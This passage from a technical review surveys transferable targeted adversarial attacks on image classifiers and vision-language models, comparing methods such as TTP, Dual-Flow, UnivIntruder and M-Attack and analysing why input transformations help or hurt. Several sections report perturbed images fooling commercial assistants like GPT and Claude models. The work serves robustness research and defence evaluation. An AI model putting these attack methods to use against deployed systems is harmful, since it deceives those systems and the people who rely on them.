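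They also varied where in the image the crops came from, with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the victim. Crops from the centre gave 33.0%, crops from the corners 33.6% and crops from anywhere 39.4%, so the crop does not need to show the main object. Replacing the crops with random noise gave 3.1%. They did not test crops of other photographs. If those worked equally well, the benefit would come from variety in general rather than from using parts of the attacked image.

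The Everywhere attack's ablation also suggests that variety helps. With nine blocks per step, a 4 by 4 grid leaves out seven blocks at random, while a 3 by 3 grid uses every block every time. The 3 by 3 grid transferred worse than finer grids, which the paper attributes to the lack of randomness. Its larger blocks could also explain the result, so running the 4 by 4 grid with a fixed set of nine blocks would be a cleaner test.

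## 2021 to 2026: targets given as images, text or learned codes

The attacks described so far define the target as a class number, which only identifies one of the surrogate's outputs. The attack has to get everything else from the surrogate, including the class's shapes and textures and anything peculiar to that network. From 2021, researchers tried richer descriptions of the target, such as photographs or text.

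### A generator that imitates real photographs

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, trained a generator, a network that turns any picture into an adversarial example in a single pass. Their method, TTP, keeps the surrogate fixed and repeats these operations:

1. Draw a batch of ordinary pictures and a batch of real photographs of the target class.
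2. Make a second copy of each ordinary picture and rotate it, crop it, flip it or change its colours.
3. Pass both copies through the generator, smooth the results slightly and clip them to the budget.
4. Compare the surrogate's outputs for the perturbed pictures with its outputs for the real photographs, and adjust the generator to make them more alike.

Write $P$ for the surrogate's class probabilities on a perturbed picture and $Q$ for its probabilities on a real photograph of the target. The main part of the loss is

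$$D(P\|Q) + D(Q\|P), \qquad D(P\|Q) = \sum_j P_j \log\frac{P_j}{Q_j}$$

This sum is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. Suppose the surrogate gives a real photograph 80% for "fire truck", 15% for "tow truck" and 5% for a third class, and gives a perturbed picture 98%, 1% and 1%. The cross-entropy loss for "fire truck" is then only 0.02, so an ordinary targeted attack can barely reduce it further. TTP's loss is still 0.48, because the perturbed picture lacks the real one's slight resemblance to a tow truck. Matching all the probabilities may push the generator to add features of real fire trucks instead of whatever raises the "fire truck" score fastest. A further loss term trains the generator to make the similarities among perturbed pictures in a batch match those among the real photographs.

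The table gives targeted success rates in per cent with a budget of 16, averaged over ten target classes. ResNet-50 was the surrogate in every row except the last. CDA is an older generator that relies on the surrogate's class boundaries.

| Attack | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | Wide ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DI with momentum | 9.1 | 15.5 | 12.6 |
| CDA | 64.6 | 73.6 | 69.3 |
| TTP | 78.2 | 81.6 | 78.3 |
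| TTP, trained on paintings | 73.1 | 84.8 | 75.9 |
| TTP, four ResNets as surrogates | 90.4 | 94.4 | 92.6 |

The large lead over DI is weak evidence about generators in general, because long runs with the logit loss later closed most of the gap on DenseNet-121. The lead over CDA is better evidence for the matching loss. In an ablation against a VGG-16 trained on stylised pictures, the matching loss alone more than doubled the success of the older generators, and adding the transformed copies brought another large gain.

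The ten target classes were also fairly easy. When Naseer and colleagues used 100, TTP's success fell to 69.6% on VGG-19 and 77.5% on DenseNet-121. Adversarial training remained a strong defence. Two ResNet-50s trained against small per-pixel perturbations classified only 4.6% and 0.6% of images as the target class.

Naseer and colleagues describe TTP as independent of labels because its loss never uses a class number. TTP even worked with features from MoCo, a network that learns from unlabelled pictures. But the attacker still needs a collection of target photographs, and the researchers used labels to choose theirs, taking 1,300 per target from the matching ImageNet class.

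### One generator for many classes

TTP needs a new generator for every target, which means 1,000 generators to cover ImageNet. A multi-target generator takes the label $c$ as a second input and learns all its targets together:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,c}\left[L\big(f(x + G_\theta(x,c)),\, c\big)\right]$$

The generator $G_\theta$ needs the label as numbers. C-GSP uses a one-hot code, a list with a 1 for the chosen class and 0 everywhere else. In this code "hen" is as far from "cock" as from "fire truck", so the code contains no information about what a class looks like. CGNC uses CLIP's embedding of the class name, a list of numbers that is usually similar for related classes.

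Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks*, argue that any such one-dimensional list loses the layout of the object. Their generator, 2D-TGAF, gets its code from Stable Diffusion 2, a text-to-image model. They run that model once per class and keep its internal representation, four grids of 64 by 64 numbers. The generator shrinks the grids to fit its own features of the input picture and combines the two. During training, 2D-TGAF blanks out two random blocks of the perturbation so that the rest has to produce the target class.

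The table gives average targeted success on six convolutional victim models, computed from Liu and colleagues' results for eight target classes at a perturbation budget of 16. The Everywhere figures come from the conference version of their paper, where they added that attack, combined with clean feature mixup, as a stronger per-image baseline.

| Attack | Form of the target | Inception v3 surrogate (%) | ResNet-152 surrogate (%) |
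|---|---|---|---|
| Logit loss, per image | Class number | 3.2 | 9.9 |
| Everywhere with feature mixup, per image | Class number | 42.4 | 54.7 |
| C-GSP | One-hot code | 51.1 | 47.0 |
| CGNC | CLIP text vector | 52.8 | 58.4 |
| 2D-TGAF with its code replaced | CLIP text vector | 62.7 | 59.9 |
| 2D-TGAF | Two-dimensional code | 68.9 | 64.3 |

The generators in the last two rows differ only in the code. Switching to the two-dimensional code added about 6 points with Inception v3 and 4 with ResNet-152. The Inception v3 gain is well under half of the 16-point lead over CGNC. Replacing 2D-TGAF's masking with CGNC's lowered the score by 9 points on the same surrogate, so how the generator was trained mattered more than the shape of the code.

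Even the 4 to 6 points may not come from the second dimension, because the two codes come from different models and the diffusion code contains far more numbers. Shuffling the positions in the grid would show whether the layout matters. If success stayed the same, the benefit would have come from the extra information about the class.

DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an incoming picture and then uses a diffusion model to clean it, cut the targeted success rate of both generators, 2D-TGAF and CGNC, to below 1% on every network tested. Liu and colleagues caution that the networks didn't necessarily recover the right answer, since cleaning can also remove details they need to classify the picture correctly.

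### Dual-Flow

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Flow*, did better with a one-dimensional code. A diffusion model normally makes a picture by removing noise in small steps, and it can run the same steps in the other direction. Dual-Flow uses both directions:

1. An unaltered copy of Stable Diffusion moves the picture a quarter of the way towards noise in six steps, with no target.
2. A fine-tuned copy takes six steps back, guided by CLIP's embedding of "a photo of a" followed by the class name.
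3. The attack clips the result to the budget around the original picture.

In training, the method predicts the finished picture at each of the six return steps, clips it and measures the surrogate's cross-entropy loss for the target class. It then updates the second copy before taking the next step. At later steps, the second copy therefore trains on pictures that earlier steps have already moved towards the target, as in a real attack. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, a version that added random noise instead of following the fixed path reached at most 46.0% on victim models, compared with 70.8% for the full method.

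Dual-Flow averaged 74.0% on the same six victims with Inception v3 as the surrogate. It beat 2D-TGAF by 5 to 6 points on each surrogate, so a two-dimensional code is not necessary for good transfer. However, Dual-Flow gets two-dimensional knowledge of the class from the diffusion model, which is also the source of 2D-TGAF's code. Both results are consistent with the explanation that transfer improves when a method uses a model that can already generate images of the target class.

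The pictures before clipping support this. They keep the original's layout and colours but resemble the target class, and each of the six victim models classified between 88% and 97% of those made with Inception v3 as that class. Clipping removes much of the change, but ResNet-152 still classified 74.6% of the perturbations as the target class when they were rescaled to a visible range and shown alone, compared with 10.6% of CGNC's.

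Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned Dual-Flow separately for each target. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the paper's average is 76.1%, but that includes the surrogate itself. The average over the six victims is 73.2%, so the fine-tuning added only 2 to 3 points. It added 17 points to CGNC with Inception v3, which suggests that CGNC's generator was too small to learn several classes well at once.

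### A target described in words

Xu and colleagues also start from text. Their attack, UnivIntruder, adds the same perturbation to every picture. It computes this perturbation on public pictures from other classes, with CLIP as the only surrogate. The attack needs the victim model's class names but none of its training pictures.

CLIP has one encoder for images, $E_I$, and one for text, $E_T$, and both produce embeddings in the same space. For a public picture $x$ with label $y$, the attack scores each class name $k$ of the victim by

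$$s_k = \cos\big(E_I(x+\delta) - E_I(x),\; E_T(k) - E_T(y)\big)$$

The score is high when the perturbation moves the picture's embedding in the direction from the old label to $k$. Subtracting the original picture's embedding removes peculiarities of the public data. If all the public pictures had a blue tint, for example, the tint would affect both image embeddings and largely cancel out. The attack treats the scores as logits and lowers the cross-entropy loss for the target, after randomly rotating, shifting, flipping and rescaling the picture and blanking out three random patches.

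This loss never saturates, a useful property that the paper does not discuss. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so with 1,000 classes and the loss as written, the target's probability can't exceed 0.7%. This limit also makes the loss push against all the other classes almost equally, much as cross-entropy does at a very high temperature.

On CIFAR-10, average success fell from 96.3% at the default budget of 32 to 71.1% at a budget of 16. Xu and colleagues submitted 100 altered ImageNet pictures by hand to commercial services, using a budget of 16 and "hen" as the target. They report success rates of up to 84% on image search engines and up to 80% on GPT-4 and Claude 3.5.

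### A picture as the target

A vision-language model answers questions about a picture in free text, so an attacker has no class list from which to choose a target. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) starts from a caption that the attacker wants the victim model to produce. On a public model such as CLIP, matching the altered picture's embedding to that of a target picture worked better than matching it to the caption's. The paper warns that matching the caption may be unreliable because such models can treat a sentence as an unordered set of words. Most later attacks also match a target picture.

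Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, found that matching whole pictures overfits the surrogates. The altered pictures scored the highest similarity to the target on the surrogates but had the lowest success rate on commercial models. The perturbations were spread almost evenly over the picture and had little recognisable detail. When these attacks failed, the victim models often described the picture as blurry or abstract, which suggests that they detected the perturbation but not the target.

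At each step, M-Attack takes a random crop covering at least half of the altered picture and enlarges it to full size. It then adjusts the picture to bring the crop's embedding, on several CLIP models, closer to that of the target picture or a random crop of the target. Since any part of the picture may have to match the target on its own, details of the target accumulate in many places. Crops of this size usually share the centre, so the perturbation concentrates there most. Self-universality had earlier used random crops for a similar purpose with classifiers.

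FOA-Attack, a successor, aligns both the overall embedding and local features with the target's. The local features are those the transformers in these models compute for each patch of a picture. The 2026 attack on six commercial models mentioned earlier adds visual invariance to this approach.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, found a weakness in M-Attack. The gradients from two crops were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity below 0.1, even when the crops shared most of their pixels. The researchers attribute this to the transformer's fixed patches. Moving a crop by a pixel changes the contents of every patch and therefore the transformer's gradient, while the gradient pattern of ResNet-50 stays much the same.

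M-Attack-V2 therefore averages the gradients of several crops at each step. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one crop's gradient and $\rho$ is the average correlation between different crops' deviations from the mean, the variance of an average over $K$ crops is at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\rho\,\sigma^2$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, ten crops reduce the variance to 19% of its original value and 100 crops reduce it to 11%. The second term measures shared noise that more crops can't remove, because $\rho$ describes deviations from the shared direction. Zhao and colleagues instead interpret the term as the shared direction itself, which averaging preserves.

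M-Attack-V2 also stops cropping the target picture heavily, because each new crop changes the goal of the attack. Instead, it combines the target with a few other pictures of similar content and alters them only mildly. Like TTP, it defines the target by several real pictures. The method also uses momentum and a new selection of surrogate models with different patch sizes.

| Victim | Test | M-Attack (%) | M-Attack-V2 (%) |
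|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1 | March 2025 | over 90 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Autumn 2026 | 40 | 60 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Autumn 2026 | 40 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Autumn 2026 | 85 | 97 |

The first row comes from Li and colleagues and the others from a revised version of Zhao and colleagues' paper. Li and colleagues judged the victim models' descriptions using an automated rating called GPTScore and a new measure that checks for keywords from the target picture. The newer paper also reports keyword matches alongside its success rates. A description can pass such a test without naming the exact object, so these percentages are not comparable with success rates on a fixed list of 1,000 classes.

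M-Attack clearly did worse on the newer OpenAI models than on those of 2025, although differences in pictures or judging could explain part of the drop. V2's gains over M-Attack are more reliable because both attacks were tested on the same victim models. Some of the improvement may come from extra computation, as with the earlier attacks that average many copies.

### What the preparation costs

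Generators take a long time to train, but each attack then takes one pass, or twelve short steps for Dual-Flow, instead of hundreds of steps per picture. The table compares the amount of training, calculated from the published settings. ImageNet's training set has about 1.28 million pictures.

| Method | Pictures needed | Perturbed pictures processed in training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit attack, 300 steps | None | None (300 steps per attacked picture) | One adversarial example |
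| TTP | 50,000, plus 1,300 of the target | About 2 million | Generator for one class |
| 2D-TGAF | ImageNet training set | About 13 million | Generator for several classes |
| Dual-Flow | ImageNet training set | About 400,000, at six steps each | Generator for several classes |
| UnivIntruder | Public pictures of other classes | 320,000 | One perturbation for one class |

By this count, training TTP for one class takes about as many surrogate gradients as running the logit attack on 6,700 pictures. A per-image attack therefore takes less computation for a few pictures, but a generator takes far less for a hundred thousand pictures with the same target. The table leaves out the training of CLIP and Stable Diffusion, which took far more computation than any of these attacks, but the attacker can use them already trained.

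### Access to the victim's training data

The comparison between generators and per-image attacks is uneven because TTP, 2D-TGAF and Dual-Flow train directly on ImageNet, the data set on which the victims also trained. A per-image attack benefits from that data only through its surrogate. When TTP used paintings in place of the ordinary ImageNet pictures, success on the three victims changed by between −5 and +3 points, which suggests that access to those pictures matters little. The photographs of the target still came from ImageNet in that test, and replacing them with photographs from elsewhere would show how much they contribute.

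The per-image attacks also have an unrealistic advantage, because their surrogates were trained on the victims' training data. Xu and colleagues tested how much this matters by replacing the surrogate in three older attacks. The table shows average targeted success on ImageNet victims for the target "hen".

| Attack | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet (%) | CLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaled logits | 40.6 | 9.4 |
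| Feature-space fine-tuning | 65.3 | 11.2 |
| CGNC | 66.9 | 28.2 |
| UnivIntruder | – | 69.7 |

The sharp drop in the first three rows suggests that success between ImageNet models can greatly overstate success against a victim with private data. But the swap also replaced a convolutional network with a transformer, so the drop does not measure the effect of the data alone. CGNC's success on ResNet victims fell from 80.9% to 22.1%, but on ViT victims, which are transformers like this version of CLIP, it rose from 27.5% to 60.7%. Testing a ResNet-50 trained on other pictures would separate the two effects.

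Shared training data therefore makes a comparison unfair when only some attacks have it. If all the attacks have it, the ranking can still be fair, but the success rates are those of an unusually well-informed attacker. The tests on commercial vision-language models largely avoid this problem because the attackers used public surrogates and had no access to the companies' private training data.

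## 2021 to 2026: why transformations help, and the surrogates on which they hurt

Researchers usually adopted a transformation because it worked and explained why later. Several explanations all predict that transformations help on ordinary surrogates. Their predictions differ for robust surrogates, which are trained on adversarial examples so that small perturbations affect them less. In a 2026 experiment, DI usually made transfer from robust surrogates worse.

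### Four explanations

The first explanation, hypothesized by Xie's team, is that networks have similar decision boundaries. This explains transfer in general, but not why resizing improves it. Perhaps a perturbation that still works after resizing pushes the image further past the boundary, so small differences between models matter less. If so, DI should help most when the surrogate's and victim's boundaries already roughly agree.

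The second explanation is Lin and colleagues' model augmentation, in which each transformed copy acts as an extra surrogate. Guo, Liu and colleagues, in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space*, the paper behind OPS, try to make this precise. They define the distance between two models as the difference between their average losses:

$$d(h_1, h_2) = |F(h_1) - F(h_2)|$$

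Here $F(h)$ is the average loss of model $h$ over all images. If the surrogate and the victims all have an average loss below a small number $a$, they lie within distance $a$ of each other. The victims are therefore the surrogate's neighbours, and the attacker samples more neighbours by transforming the surrogate's input.

This distance leaves out most of what matters for transfer. Two models that each have an average loss of 0.5 are at distance zero, even if they misclassify entirely different photographs and their gradients are unrelated. An adversarial example that fools some of the surrogate's neighbours may therefore not fool the victim. The explanation also suggests that a transformation should help any surrogate that still classifies the transformed images well.

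The third explanation is that transformations prevent overfitting, as data augmentation does in training. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* adds that transformed adversarial examples are "hard examples" for the attacker, because simple transformations often make adversarial examples harmless. On this view, a transformation should help less when the surrogate has few quirks to overfit to.

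The fourth explanation is that averaging gradients over transformed copies of an image reduces noise. A network's gradient at a given image is fixed, but part of it may change completely after a very slight change to the image. Averaging cancels some of this unstable part and leaves a direction that other models are more likely to share. If the surrogate's gradient is already stable, there is little to cancel, and the transformation may only turn the gradient away from the best direction for the original image.

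Other proposals are mostly about which transformations work. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* lists several, including preserving an object's structure and changing the surrogate's internal features. Wang and colleagues report that examples tend to transfer better when they lie in flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the image have little effect on the loss. That finding would fit either the overfitting or the noise explanation.

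### The Scissors Effect

In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) kept the attack and victims fixed and varied only the surrogate and the probability $p$ with which DI transforms the image. They ran MI-FGSM for ten steps with a budget of 16 on 1,000 ImageNet images, using five sets of random draws. Their version of DI shrinks the image to between 90% and 100% of its side length, then pads it back to full size.

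The standard surrogate was an ordinary ResNet-50, and the main robust surrogate was a ResNet-50 trained with perturbations of up to 4 per pixel. The table shows untargeted success rates in per cent over all images, including any that the victim misclassified before the attack.

| Victim | Standard surrogate, no DI | Standard, p = 1 | Robust surrogate, no DI | Robust, p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
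| Inception v3 | 51.9 | 66.5 | 86.0 | 80.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 34.9 | 49.2 | 82.3 | 75.5 |
| Swin-B | 40.9 | 54.1 | 68.6 | 55.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 48.3 | 64.6 | 66.9 | 50.7 |
| Mean | 44.0 | 58.6 | 76.0 | 65.7 |

In a separate run, as $p$ increased from 0 to 1, success rose steadily by 14.9 points on the standard surrogate and fell steadily by 9.9 points on the robust one. On a second robust ResNet-50, success fell 7.5 points from 82.1%. The effect is named after the scissors shape that the rising and falling curves form when plotted together.

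With DI, the robust surrogate still did better on average, at 65.7% compared with 58.6%. But when both surrogates used DI, the standard one did much better against ConvNeXt-B.

Jiang and Chen estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the images and recalculating the effect. They counted only images that the victim classified correctly before the attack, which makes the effects larger than in the table. On the robust surrogate, DI's effect ranged from −6.1 points against Inception v3 (95% interval −8.1 to −4.2) to −19.0 against ConvNeXt-B (−21.6 to −16.4). On the standard surrogate, it ranged from +16.0 to +19.3. All eight intervals excluded zero. Resampling the four victims instead gave average effects of −12.1 (−16.9 to −7.2) on the robust surrogate and +18.0 (+16.7 to +19.1) on the standard one. Four victims are a small sample for estimating how the effect varies across models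 in general.

Jiang and Chen also added DI to ten attacks, including Admix, spectrum simulation, SIA and BSR. Against Swin-B, DI made all ten less successful on the robust surrogate and nine of them more successful on the standard surrogate, but the average changes across the ten were only −3.9 and +0.8 points. Because the attacks shared the same images and models, Jiang and Chen calculate that the ten provide about as much evidence as four or five independent attacks.

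This test used different attack software from the main test. DI lowered MI-FGSM's success rate on the robust surrogate against Swin-B by 13.1 points in the main test but by only 1.7 in this one. Without DI, the success rate was 68.6% in one test and 42.2% in the other. Jiang and Chen attribute the different success rates to the two packages' default step counts, step sizes and image preprocessing. The direction of DI's effect was the same in both tests, but its size may depend as much on the implementation as on the surrogate.

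### Resizing does most of the damage

DI changes both the size and the position of the image. To separate the two effects, Jiang and Chen tested each change alone and both together, using two standard surrogates, four robust surrogates and three victims. They enlarged the image for this test because padding a shrunken image also creates room to move it. The table shows average success in per cent.

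| Surrogates | Neither | Resizing only | Moving only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.3 | 53.0 | 57.1 | 60.2 |
| Robust | 73.5 | 64.0 | 71.4 | 61.5 |

On the robust surrogates, resizing lowered success by 9.7 points on average (95% interval 9.0 to 10.4) and moving the image lowered it by 2.3 (1.8 to 2.8). On the standard surrogates, moving the image raised success by 8.5 points and resizing raised it by 4.4.

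Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, which removes some fine detail. When Jiang and Chen switched from bilinear to bicubic interpolation, which preserves more of that detail, the drop DI caused on the robust surrogate shrank from 10.4 to 5.1 points. Blurring the gradient, as the translation-invariant attack does, lowered success against Swin-B from 67.6% to 49.2%, while DI at $p = 0.5$ lowered it only to 60.7%. These results suggest that the robust surrogate's gradient already points in a good direction and that smoothing it further mostly does harm.

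### Displacement and noise

Jiang and Chen explain the two opposite effects as a trade-off between bias and variance. Transforming the image shifts the average gradient away from the direction the attacker wants, which is the bias. Averaging several transformed gradients reduces their random variation, which is the variance. If the squared displacement is $b^2$, the noise variance of one gradient is $v$, and the attacker averages $m$ independent draws, the expected squared error is

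$$b^2 + \frac{v}{m}$$

Suppose the squared displacement is 0.5 for both surrogates and the attacker averages ten draws. The plain gradient has no displacement, so its error equals its noise variance.

| Invented surrogate | Error of the plain gradient | Error after averaging ten transformed gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy gradient | 4 | 0.5 + 4/10 = 0.9 |
| Stable gradient | 0.3 | 0.5 + 0.3/10 = 0.53 |

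The same operation cuts the first surrogate's error by more than three quarters but nearly doubles the second's. With these numbers, averaging helps only if the noise variance is above about 0.56.

This simplifies the real attack considerably. DI draws only one transformation per step, and under the formula a single transformation ($m = 1$) always increases the error. Any benefit must then come from combining gradients across steps, for example through momentum, while the image keeps changing. The attack also uses only the signs of the combined gradient, so a smaller squared error does not guarantee a better step.

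Jiang and Chen measured both parts on 15 real surrogates, using 20 transformed gradients per image. On the standard ResNet-50, the averaged gradient had 6% of the variance of a single plain gradient. On the main robust ResNet-50 it had 138%, because the random resizing added more variation than the averaging removed. The displacement was almost the same on both, at 93% and 92% of the plain gradient's length. The averaged gradient had lower variance than the plain gradient on all six standard surrogates and higher variance on eight of the nine robust ones.

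The ninth robust surrogate, a ResNet-50 whose training included perturbations of up to 8 per pixel, does not fit the explanation. Its gradient was as noisy as those of standard surrogates, and averaging cut the variance to 3%, so DI should have helped. Instead, DI lowered the surrogate's success against Swin-B by 6.6 points.

Other tests gave only partial support. DI slightly reduced the agreement between the gradient signs of robust surrogates and victims, but the change was far too small to explain a loss of ten points. Spectrum simulation was the attack that lost most (15.6 points) when Jiang and Chen added DI on the robust surrogate. They predicted that this attack would make gradients more stable, but in their measurements it made them less stable. They therefore present the mechanism as a candidate, with much weaker support than the effect itself.

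Even so, this account fits the results on robust surrogates better than the other three. Shared boundaries do not explain why DI hurts a surrogate that transfers so well without it. Preventing overfitting could explain a smaller gain on robust surrogates, but a loss requires some harmful effect, such as displacement. The extra-surrogates explanation could still hold if robust networks classify resized images much less accurately, which would be easy to test.

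### A test of gradient stability

If stable gradients cause the harm, an attacker could check the surrogate before deciding whether to use DI. Jiang and Chen add a small random change of at most 1 per pixel to an image and compare the gradients before and after. They repeat this five times and average the cosines between the gradients:

$$\text{LGC}(x) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} \cos\big(\nabla L(x),\, \nabla L(x+\xi_k)\big)$$

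LGC stands for local gradient consistency, and $\xi_k$ is the $k$-th random change. A value of 1 means the gradient's direction did not change. The ordinary ResNet-50 scored about 0.64, and the main robust one scored 0.98. Jiang and Chen's rule switches DI off if a surrogate's average LGC is above 0.92 and otherwise sets $p$ to 0.8.

They fixed the rule and recorded its predictions before testing it on seven ImageNet surrogates they had not yet used in attacks. The rule correctly predicted the direction of DI's effect for all seven, although one effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The five standard surrogates gained 9.8 to 23.3 points, while the two robust ones lost 2.2 and 0.8.

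The rule did much worse on CIFAR-100, where it was right for three of seven surrogates. DI's effects there ranged from −0.1 to +1.5 points, so a correct prediction would have made little difference. The effect on CIFAR-10 was clearer than on CIFAR-100 but smaller than on ImageNet. At $p = 0.5$, four standard surrogates gained 2 to 4 points and two robust ones lost about 4.

An attacker usually knows how the surrogate was trained and could switch DI off for robust models. This simpler rule and the gradient test were each right for 21 of 27 combinations of model and data set. The gradient test might still be useful for a downloaded model with an unknown training history, but Jiang and Chen did not test such a case.

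### The consequence for testing defences

A weaker attack makes the victim look more robust. With the robust surrogate, ConvNeXt-B classified 33.1% of the altered images correctly when the attack didn't use DI and 49.3% when it used DI at $p = 1$. A tester who ran only the attack with DI would credit the model with 16 points of robustness it doesn't have. Jiang and Chen therefore advise against leaving DI on by default.

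However, the large losses all came against ordinary victims, and testers often want to evaluate adversarially trained ones. On CIFAR-10, with $p = 0.8$, DI lowered one robust surrogate's success by 6.8 points against an ordinary VGG-16 but raised it by 0.1 against a robust victim. The CIFAR-100 tests used only robust victims, which Jiang and Chen mention as a possible reason for the tiny effects there. DI may distort tests of adversarially trained models much less than the ImageNet results suggest. Running the attack with and without DI and reporting the stronger result avoids the problem for both kinds of victim.

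### Slightly robust surrogates

*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) had found earlier that a small amount of adversarial training makes a surrogate much better for targeted attacks. The surrogates were ResNet-50s trained on perturbations limited in overall length instead of in the change to each pixel. The paper's attacks used 1,000 images with random targets, 300 steps, a budget of 16, and the combination of DI, blurring and momentum from Zhao and colleagues.

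The table shows targeted success rates in per cent. The first column gives the largest perturbation length used in training the surrogate, which is zero for the standard network.

| Training length | Loss | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | DenseNet-121 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cross-entropy | 9.6 | 10.6 | 40.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0 | Logit | 40.0 | 43.6 | 77.9 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | Cross-entropy | 59.4 | 50.8 | 78.8 | 8.6 | 2.4 |
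| 0.1 | Logit | 78.8 | 73.1 | 84.0 | 33.4 | 11.2 |
| 1 | Cross-entropy | 69.3 | 58.2 | 69.9 | 29.9 | 19.9 |
| 1 | Logit | 62.4 | 55.0 | 67.0 | 36.0 | 26.7 |

The surrogate mattered more than the loss, since cross-entropy on the slightly robust surrogate beat the logit loss on the standard one for all ten victims in the full comparison. When the surrogate's training length was 1, cross-entropy beat the logit loss on seven of the eight convolutional victims, so the logit loss's usual advantage does not hold for every surrogate. Convolutional victims were easiest to attack with a training length of about 0.1, while the transformers required a greater length. Success against adversarially trained victims rose substantially as the surrogate became more robust.

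Springer and colleagues attribute this to shared features. They altered 990 pictures so that their internal features on the surrogate imitated those of ten target photographs, then measured how similar the features were on each victim. With VGG-16 as the victim, the average cosine similarity was 0.33 for the standard surrogate, 0.53 for one with a training length of 0.1, and 0.33 again for one with a length of 5. The researchers suggest that slightly robust networks rely on features that many other networks also use, but that stronger training makes them stop using fragile features that ordinary victims still depend on.

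These results are consistent with the Scissors Effect, even though all the attacks included DI. They compare surrogates, and a robust surrogate can be far better than a standard one even if DI weakens it. Jiang and Chen show both effects in a test on ResNet-50s that differed only in the strength of their training. The table gives untargeted success rates against Swin-B in per cent.

| Largest change per pixel in training | 0 (standard) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
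|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without DI | 41.2 | 88.4 | 86.0 | 78.4 | 62.2 | 44.4 |
| With DI | 54.2 | 82.9 | 79.1 | 65.9 | 51.3 | 37.8 |
| Difference in points | +13.0 | −5.5 | −6.9 | −12.5 | −10.9 | −6.6 |

Making the surrogate slightly robust more than doubled the success rate without DI, and adding DI reversed a small part of that gain. Against a ViT-B victim, DI's effects at 0.5 and 1 were too close to zero to tell whether it helped or hurt, and it clearly hurt only from 2 upwards. The point at which DI starts to hurt therefore depends on the victim.

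Springer and colleagues' best surrogate for convolutional victims may lie below that point. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 pixel image by 0.5 on the 0 to 255 scale produces a change with an overall length of about 0.76 when pixel values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. That is well above the length of 0.1 used to train their surrogate. The two kinds of training are not strictly comparable, and Jiang and Chen limit their claims to training with a per-pixel budget.

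In Jiang and Chen's targeted test, DI lowered the robust surrogate's success from 2.7% to 1.8% against Swin-B and from 5.2% to 3.6% against Inception v3, in line with their other results. The test is inconclusive, though, because their standard setting is ten steps and targeted attacks with DI have needed far more. Running Springer and colleagues' 300-step attack with and without DI would show whether its results could have been even better.

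### Smoothness against similarity

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, explain why transfer rises and then falls as adversarial training becomes stronger. They track the surrogate's smoothness, which they measure by the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the input, and its gradient similarity, which is the cosine between its gradient and the victim's.

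Adversarial training penalises curvature. Near an image where the loss is at a minimum, the worst perturbation of length $\epsilon$ raises the loss by approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma\,\epsilon^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the largest curvature. Training against such perturbations therefore pushes $\sigma$ down, and a larger $\epsilon$ pushes harder. In Zhang and colleagues' measurements, most of the improvement in smoothness came at small training budgets, while similarity to the victims fell gradually. At larger budgets the surrogate was already smooth, but its similarity to the victims kept falling, and transfer became worse.

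They suspect that similarity falls because adversarial examples differ from natural images, so a robust surrogate learns from different data than the victim. To test this, they trained surrogates on data changed in other ways and compared them with surrogates whose training encouraged smoothness directly. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on CIFAR-10 against a ResNet-50 victim, with a budget of 8.

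| Training of the surrogate | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.9 | 39.4 |
| Mixup | 57.1 | 17.0 |
| Cutmix | 46.4 | 10.7 |
| Adversarial training | 87.8 | 60.7 |
| SAM | 97.5 | 74.7 |
| SAM with a penalty on sensitivity to the input | 98.6 | 85.5 |

SAM, or sharpness-aware minimisation, looks for weights around which the loss stays low. With or without the added penalty, it beat adversarial training here without training on adversarial examples. But on a ten-class subset of ImageNet with a budget of 16, adversarial training did about as well as the best combination in untargeted attacks.

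The mixup and cutmix results also show that the analogy between attacks and training is limited. Admix blends a second photograph into the image during the attack and improves transfer, but blending photographs while training the surrogate made transfer much worse. Admix looks for a perturbation that still works after blending and leaves the surrogate unchanged, whereas mixup training changes the surrogate and, in Zhang and colleagues' measurements, makes its gradients less like the victim's.

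Jiang and Chen's stability test is closely related to Zhang and colleagues' smoothness. Jiang and Chen treat the two as separate and describe smoothness as a property of the network's parameters, but Zhang and colleagues define it by changes to the input. For a small input change $\xi$, the new gradient is approximately the old one plus $H\xi$, where $H$ is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the pixels. If all the curvatures in $H$ are small relative to the gradient, the gradient's direction hardly changes and the stability score is close to 1.

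The surrogates that Zhang and colleagues made smooth without adversarial training would therefore be a good test of the noise explanation. If DI is harmful because gradients are stable, it should also hurt transfer from these surrogates. If it helps instead, the harm must come from something else that adversarial training does to a network.

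## 2022 to 2026: comparisons under equal conditions

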